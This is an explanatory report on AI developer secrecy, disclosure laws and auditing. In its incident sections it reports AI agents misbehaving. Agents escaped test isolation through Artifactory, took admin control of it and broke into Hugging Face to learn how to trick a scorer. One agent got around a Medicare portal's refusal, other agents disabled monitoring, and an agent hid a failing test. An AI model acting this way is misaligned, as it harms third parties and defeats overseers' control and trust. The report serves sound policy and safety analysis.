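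People who had nothing to do with the original system also learn from published attacks. Companies and governments used to release "anonymised" records, such as Netflix users' viewing histories, because they believed that removing names protected people. Critics voiced doubts for years with little effect. Then researchers matched real people to the records, and organisations became more cautious, although nobody could take back the records that were already public. Computer scientists also developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a dataset can reveal about any one person.

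Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. They also want developers to borrow the threat model, a statement of which attacks a system is meant to withstand and which it isn't. A hospital could use a sentence like "we have not tested whether this model resists instructions hidden in patient records", and an attacker would learn fairly little from it.

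### Where the comparison with ciphers fails

A chatbot has no equivalent of a cipher's key, a short secret that the developer could replace to make the model safe again after everything else has leaked. If someone publishes a jailbreak, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but retraining may change other behaviour, and the same trick may work with different wording. Nobody can locate the fault in a model's weights the way a cipher's designers can often identify the exact step that was wrong.

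In an invented example, someone finds a flaw that attackers would discover by themselves on day 100. If the developer knows about the flaw and can fix it, doing so takes 30 days. If nobody tells the developer, it notices the attacks 60 days after they start. The table gives the number of days in the first year on which attackers could use the flaw.

| What the finder does | The developer can fix the flaw | Nobody can fix the flaw |
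|---|---|---|
| Publishes it at once | 30 | 365 |
| Tells only the developer, who publishes after any fix | 0 | 265 |
| Tells nobody | 90 | 265 |

If a flaw can be fixed, the best choice is to tell the developer and the worst is to tell nobody. Publishing immediately is the worst choice on this measure when the flaw can't be fixed. But it may still be right if a warning lets possible victims protect themselves, because less damage would then occur on each of the 365 days.

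Hosted chatbots belong mostly in the middle column, because the developer can change the filters for every user overnight. Open-weight models are closer to the right-hand column. The developer can release a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it, as with the Netflix records. Some biological knowledge also belongs on the right, because a new vaccine takes far longer than a software update. Hall and colleagues mention that the AI researcher Sam Marks has suggested, for this reason, that biosecurity may be a better model for AI than computer security.

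Hall and colleagues describe other differences between AI and security. A bank's software is separate from its customers' data, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, which may be private, so publishing everything about the model could expose people who never used it. It can also be unclear whom to warn. If a model reproduces someone's medical records, the finder might tell the developer, the hospital that held the records or the patient, and their interests may conflict. Hall and colleagues also know of no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful because people know how it works, as can happen with a published performance measure.

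Kerckhoffs's principle is still good advice to developers about how to build safeguards. A filter that fails once someone reads its description was already weak. But the principle doesn't imply that a developer with a weak filter should publish the description before replacing it.

### Two confidential safety systems

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant to watch people work and read their records, and then grades the plant. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. At a private meeting, the chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

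The public doesn't see the grades or the reports. INPO reasons that plant workers speak more frankly, and companies criticise one another more bluntly, if the result won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The government's safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can read the reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold those that INPO had given it voluntarily.

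Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the following decades, though regulation and training changed at the same time, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Its private warnings didn't always work either, since such warnings are easy to ignore if nobody with the power to act backs them. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before March 1987, when the regulator shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping in the control room.

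The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) keeps secret the identities of people who report safety problems. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, the crew of another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their own company, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976.

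NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before putting a report in a public database. The FAA agrees not to use the reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent in about two million reports. Because people choose what to report, the database can't show how common a problem is, but a single report can reveal a confusing chart.

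The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) conceals how each plant is doing from the public but shares it with people who can put pressure on the plant's managers. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) publishes what happened in an incident without identifying who made the mistake. AI developers could copy either system, but ASRS would be harder, because removing names from a report doesn't hide much when only a few companies could have had the incident.

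### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been misusing OpenAI's internal software for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company used a program called Artifactory to supply software packages to agents in isolated tests without connecting them to the internet. In May, agents began using it to leave one another notes, and by 26 May some had exploited a flaw in it to get online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time.

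On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage, and investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the compromised system offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board the agents had made in Artifactory.

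Agents got out again the next day through a different flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

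The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence in private. On 20 July, while investigating another alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI realised during this exchange that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

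OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for the first week, so it wasn't keeping it secret. The information that might have prevented the attack was already inside the company, but it hadn't reached people who would have stopped the tests. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A rule requiring it to publish known break-ins would have made no difference before 20 July, but routinely treating escaped agents as an emergency might have helped.

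OpenAI usefully withheld some details afterwards. It told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaws privately because other companies also use the program. OpenAI (2026) made the first public statement on 21 July. It referred only to "third-party software", and an update a week later named the product.

The same statement was partly wrong in saying that the agents had broken in to steal test solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' records. They concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Test designers now have to hide how a test works from the models taking it as well as from rival developers. The early statement was still worth making, because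 other companies needed to know within days that agents could break in like this, whatever their reasons.

Three days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report once it had finished its review, and published it on 26 August. Forlini notes that the report omits the prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents and, unlike Hugging Face's report, contains no code. The prompt could help other developers judge whether the instructions had encouraged the agents to go too far. OpenAI didn't answer Forlini's question about the prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether the company had a good reason for leaving it out.

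### The Medicare portal

In an earlier incident, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking up medical spending got into a portal of national healthcare statistics run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal refused the agent's request, but the agent got around the refusal and opened files that weren't public. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, officials said the agent also used three other government websites but read only public information there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

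OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

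The most detailed timeline comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), an unsigned blog post that summarises press reports and OpenAI's account, so it needs some caution. According to the post, Services Australia read the email on 11 September, alerted the government's cybersecurity agency on the 15th and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd.

If these dates are right, 96 days passed between the intrusion and the agency's first questions. For about the first 58 days, neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed the intrusion. For about the next 26, OpenAI knew and didn't disclose it. The last 12 passed after the email arrived. Only the 26 days, a little over a quarter of the total, were secrecy in Bok's sense.

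The delay could still have caused harm. The agent had found a way to make the government's server run instructions without a password, and anyone else who discovered the same hole could have used it while OpenAI prepared its account. No evidence has emerged that anyone did. There is a strong argument for keeping such a hole secret from the public until it is closed, but that argument doesn't justify keeping it from the server's owner. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it wanted to provide a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A month earlier, OpenAI had shared preliminary findings with Hugging Face within a day.

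### California's lawsuit

Pennsylvania joined 14 other American states in demanding transparency from OpenAI about the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI describes it as a prototype that it was only testing internally.

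California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, in breach of California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint's causal claim is about testing, and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given a flawed testing environment. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a separate allegation about secrecy, that nobody knows the true extent of the violations or the future risk because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

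OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about the incident, publishing its own technical report and independent ones. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

The state's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also draws on OpenAI's public admission in October that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. Other developers may decide to look less carefully or write less down after seeing such disclosures used in a lawsuit. ASRS reduces this problem by protecting people who report honest mistakes, but its protection doesn't cover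 accidents, and a break-in at another company's servers would probably count as one. It might cover the earlier escapes, which would have been more useful to hear about.

### The dismissed researchers

Employees often know about a danger before anyone else, so a company's secrecy rules also affect who can warn about it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had set their messages with the outside researcher to disappear.

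OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. According to its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the investigation found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. The company denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for doing so.

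The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he writes. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. The researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

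Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, which protects the people involved but also hides the evidence for its account. Disappearing messages could be a sign of guilt or an ordinary precaution among people who discuss security.

Wang also warned that employees would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside groups. There is no public evidence of how many have kept quiet, and this is hard to measure. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it hasn't. ITPro reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR.

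The disputed information was sensitive for both commercial and safety reasons. The researchers had been warning inside OpenAI that new designs could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Rivals would pay a lot to learn about those designs. Anthropic also restricts this kind of information. Its agreement to give METR's staff access like that of its own employees excludes model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

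### When disclosure is compulsory

If secrecy causes harm, forcing companies to disclose ought to reduce it. Other industries have tried this, with mixed results.

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade, usually A, B or C, in the window. In a 2003 paper, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The policy looked like a clear success. Anyone could understand a grade, and a restaurant could improve its grade by cleaning the kitchen.

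But in 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the fall in illness with more data and found that the evidence didn't support attributing it to the grades. California's largest recorded salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before the grades began, so illness would have fallen there anyway. The same method also showed a similar "effect" in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. Higher inspection scores are ambiguous too, because inspectors may have been reluctant to give a restaurant 89 points when 90 earned it an A.

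The evidence on heart surgery is more worrying. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after bypass operations for each hospital and surgeon. David Dranove and three colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, and found that surgeons and hospitals had shifted towards operating on healthier people. The statisticians had adjusted the death rates for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of frailty that don't appear in the data. Turning frail patients away therefore improves the surgeon's published record. Patients did become better matched to hospitals, with sicker ones more likely to go to teaching hospitals. But overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest.

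The study covers only the first few years, and surgeons or statisticians may have adapted later. It still shows that publishing an accurate, relevant number can do harm if the people it measures can improve it without doing better work. An AI developer that had to publish its rate of dangerous medical answers could lower that rate by making its model refuse to answer anyone who sounded seriously ill. One that had to publish every incident could search its old records less thoroughly and miss incidents like the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI found only by going back through them.

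These studies support requiring outside measurement more than requiring publication alone. Restaurants don't choose when they are inspected, but a developer that picks its own tests and counts its own incidents can much more easily improve its reported numbers without improving the model.

### Which secrets reduce harm

Withholding information from an audience reduces harm if its members would do more damage with the information than they would prevent. This can differ between audiences, as it did for Australia's government and the public, so it is often better to debate who should receive the information than whether to publish it.

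Confidential disclosure carries its own risk, because the recipient might leak. Let *P* be the harm that a recipient would prevent, *M* the harm that would follow if the information became public, and *q* the chance that the recipient leaks it. Telling the recipient is worthwhile if

*P* > *qM*.

If an auditor would prevent 10 units of harm and a leak would cause 500, the developer should tell the auditor as long as the chance of a leak is below 2%. That chance grows with the number of recipients. If each of 50 people has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. This is a good reason to give the most dangerous details to very few people, but not to withhold them from everyone, unless a leak would cause enormous harm or the recipient couldn't do anything useful with them.

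The recipient of a warning also has to be able to act on it. The staff on call at OpenAI in June had a warning and let the test continue. Giving the same warning to an outside body with no authority might have achieved as little.

Many secrets should be temporary. A developer can disclose a software flaw after most users have installed the fix, and test questions after the test is retired. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous may never be safe to publish. A developer that withholds something can usually say which of these cases it resembles without revealing the content. If it can't, it may be keeping the secret more to avoid embarrassment than to stop attackers.

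The developer is also a biased judge of *P* and *M*. A leak to competitors hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a missed fault falls on other people, so it will tend to overestimate *M* and underestimate *P*. Model architecture is the hardest case, but an auditor may not need the full design. To address the dismissed researchers' main worry, the auditor would need to know whether the next model will still write out its reasoning in readable text, and whether that text still reflects what the model does.

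## What the law requires developers to tell, and whom

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI developers to disclose information, but few of these duties require disclosure to the public. Typically, a company must publish one document, send another to officials who keep it confidential, and hold a third in its own files.

| Law | The public gets | Officials get in confidence | An auditor gets in confidence | Nobody automatically gets |
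|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Reports of serious incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | Passages redacted from the published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, sooner after an incident | Nothing | The same |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Much the same as in New York | The unredacted documents | Details the audit doesn't need |
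| California's AB 2013 | A summary of the training data | Nothing | Nothing | The datasets themselves |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the training content | Technical documentation, reports of serious incidents | Access to the model, if the Commission appoints an expert | Whatever the Commission doesn't ask for |

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The act applies to developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a general-purpose model. Most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

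SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot that tells patients the wrong drug dose, harming them one at a time, falls outside this definition, so its developer could keep quiet about the fault without breaking the act.

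Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of using models internally. A developer that makes a "material modification" to it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The kind of unexplained change that Zhu studied could now be illegal. But the act doesn't define "material", so a developer can still argue that a change was too small to explain.

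A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report, but one that appears weeks after the release, like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would be too late if the model was above the threshold. Since the act requires only summaries, a developer could comply without revealing how many times its testers tried an attack.

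Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. About every three months, a large developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials may therefore learn of a powerful model that the public doesn't know exists. A developer that never assessed this risk would have nothing to summarise, but it might then be breaking its own framework, which must describe how it assesses the risk.

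Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary with anonymized, aggregated information.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the fourth kind could apply, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agent in the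 Australian Medicare portal got past somebody else's controls and probably falls outside all four. If so, OpenAI's 26 days of silence wouldn't have broken any deadline in the act. The act also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, although data breach laws might.

#### Redactions

A developer that publishes a document under SB 53 may remove passages where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the full text for five years.

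A developer could write, for example, that it had removed two paragraphs on how it guards its weights because a thief could use them. Readers would then know roughly what was missing and why. But they couldn't check the explanation, and no official approves redactions in advance or automatically receives the full text. The five-year rule still preserves the evidence in case the attorney general investigates.

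The trade-secret ground lets developers withhold more than safety requires. A developer doesn't have to show that withholding a passage would make the public safer, or weigh what a competitor could gain from the passage against what a hospital could learn from it.

#### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

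Journalists and outside researchers aren't on the list of recipients, so the protection wouldn't cover messages like those at issue in OpenAI's dismissals. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller developers above the computing threshold, though they have some of the same duties.

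### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of SB 53, including the redaction rule and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical incident, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

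New York's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme through a special office, which can add reporting requirements by regulation. This may matter more than the shorter deadline, since the office could ask for information that nobody foresaw needing in 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final act dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection that were in earlier drafts.

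Illinois included audits in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of advanced AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. But the developer can ban note-taking, impose confidentiality and require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises.

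Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state gets a redacted copy too, and the developer can still redact the report if officials ask to see it. Another clause exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. Ordinarily, though, a private auditor will know more than the regulator. The act doesn't expressly allow the auditor to take an alarming finding to the state if the developer objects.

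The audit also covers only the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements. A company that wrote a weak framework and followed it carefully could therefore get a good audit report even if its model was dangerous.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act entitles officials to much more. Since August 2025, developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing and energy the training used. This is much of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. Businesses that build the model into their own products are entitled to a shorter set of information about its abilities and limitations.

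The public gets a summary of the training content. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and, for text gathered from the web, the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A novelist might learn that a developer had used a site full of pirated books, but not whether her own book was among them. The summary is mostly useful for copyright, though it can also help trace planted data.

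Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, but they must still publish the public summary. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations were used in training, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

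Article 78 requires officials to protect any trade secrets and source code they receive and to request only what they strictly need. A developer therefore can't refuse a valid request just because the answer is a trade secret.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory gives the AI Office a model report with its evaluation results, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The office's copy is unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The signatory publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out commercially sensitive details. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain bound by the act.

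The Commission couldn't enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's new powers, which include the power to demand documents, access models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

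### xAI's challenge to California's data law

California's other disclosure law, AB 2013, covers almost any generative AI system available to the state's residents, however small the model. According to an official description included in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the law applies to systems released or substantially modified since January 2022. Developers must post information about their training data, such as its sources, when they collected it and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no clause that lets developers redact trade secrets.

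xAI sued in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company calling it "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how xAI develops its models. The company argues that this takes its property without compensation. It adds that the law is too vague and that it violates the First Amendment by compelling speech.

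The property argument has some precedent. In 1984 the US Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets in Monsanto's pesticide data were property, and that revealing them could be a taking if the company had submitted the data under a legal promise of confidentiality. Monsanto couldn't make that claim about data it submitted after the law had changed to allow disclosure. AI developers had no such promise, though some chose their data years before AB 2013 existed. California can answer that the law requires only a high-level summary, which a company could write without revealing anything valuable.

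In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he let xAI bring the case but found its trade-secret claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". To prove that particular information is a trade secret, xAI has to tell the court what it is, but courts can seal such evidence, so xAI's rivals need not see it.

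American courts usually let governments require companies to state plain facts about a product, such as the calories in a meal, but they are stricter about other compelled speech. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law against the compelled-speech claim, argues that people need information about AI systems to make decisions as consumers and citizens. This is persuasive for personal data, because someone might avoid a chatbot trained on private messages, but less so for the number of items in a dataset, which few customers could use.

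xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) gives a timetable in which xAI filed its opening brief in May and California's reply was due in July. No ruling on the appeal seems to have been published. AB 2013 remains in force, but Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) cautions that the March decision didn't establish that it is constitutional.

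### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government has relied on voluntary disclosure. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that created a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government early access to their latest models. The National Security Agency has a central role, so developers would be disclosing to one of the most secretive parts of the government.

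On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Under those terms, auditors and directors will probably learn more than the public. The accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. OpenAI has nonetheless made agreements with outside evaluators since signing it.

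### What the authorities have enforced, and what they could

The clearest enforcement so far came in August 2026, when the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. The Commission first checks compliance through technical discussions with developers, and it does not appear to have fined a model developer under the act since making the requests.

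No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public either. The reported claims in California's lawsuit against OpenAI rest on older, more general laws. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may be one reason, though the state may also have preferred laws that let it seek broader remedies.

The binding laws penalise a developer for failing to tell a particular audience something specific, and none of these laws makes secrecy in itself a breach of safety. California could penalise a large developer for hiding a critical incident from the Office of Emergency Services, but not for telling the office and refusing to talk to newspapers. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a description of their training data, so describing it to an official in private wouldn't be enough.

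New York and Illinois come closer to banning secret models. From January 2027, large developers can't develop or operate an advanced model in either state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, so the states treat the omission as a missed registration rather than a sign of danger.

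Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the information it receives isn't enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model. This resembles the burden-of-proof claim more than the identity claim, because the Commission is acting on a lack of information and doesn't presume that the model is dangerous.

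American developers can be penalized for making misleading statements or ignoring their own frameworks, as well as for secrecy. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce systemic risks, regardless of what they disclose. The state laws have no such requirement. New York's original RAISE Act would have prohibited large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version dropped this ban and kept the duty to publish.

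## How much auditors can find out with different kinds of access

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, and the European Commission can already appoint experts to examine a model. Their findings will depend heavily on what the developer lets them see. An auditor who can only type questions into a chatbot can learn little more than a customer can, while one who reads the training records and interviews staff may learn things the chief executive doesn't know.

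Later work on this subject starts from the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) that auditors can't rigorously audit an AI system if they can only query it. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than query them. In 2021, Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

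### Questions, internals and records

Black-box access means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. It is enough to check a claim such as "this model refuses to help with hacking, even under the best-known jailbreaks", because one bad answer disproves it. It can't establish that no phrase will make the model reveal a customer's passwords. A five-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 20,000 has 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> possibilities, and an auditor trying a million a second would need about 100 million years to test them all. The auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the questions in advance can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

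*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the actual system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not sufficient. The paper is less convincing when it describes the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. They match only if the developer gives the auditor the same model as everyone else and the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in ordinary use.

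With partial access, often called grey-box, an auditor sees some of what happens between question and answer. The auditor might see the model's written reasoning, the probabilities it gave to other possible words, or some of its activations, the numbers that pass through the network. Suppose an agent reports that its code works even though one test failed, and the developer says this was an honest slip. The auditor might find written reasoning in which the agent decides to leave the failure out. But the auditor can't tell from the reasoning alone whether the developer trained the model to write innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI's researchers found that training can have this effect.

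White-box access covers the weights, all the activations and the ability to retrain the model. An auditor can also compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to search systematically for bad answers. To test a claim like "we removed the model's knowledge of nerve agents", the auditor can retrain the model on a few examples and see whether the knowledge comes back. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. But an auditor can't tell from the weights whether anyone at the company reviews the changes that agents make to its software.

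Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box access" to mean access to training data, code, documents, internal test results and details of how people use the system. Brundage and colleagues would add interviews with staff. An auditor with the training data can check whether the developer removed papers on making viruses more infectious. The auditor still has to test the finished model to find out whether it can provide that information, because the model may have pieced the information together from other material.

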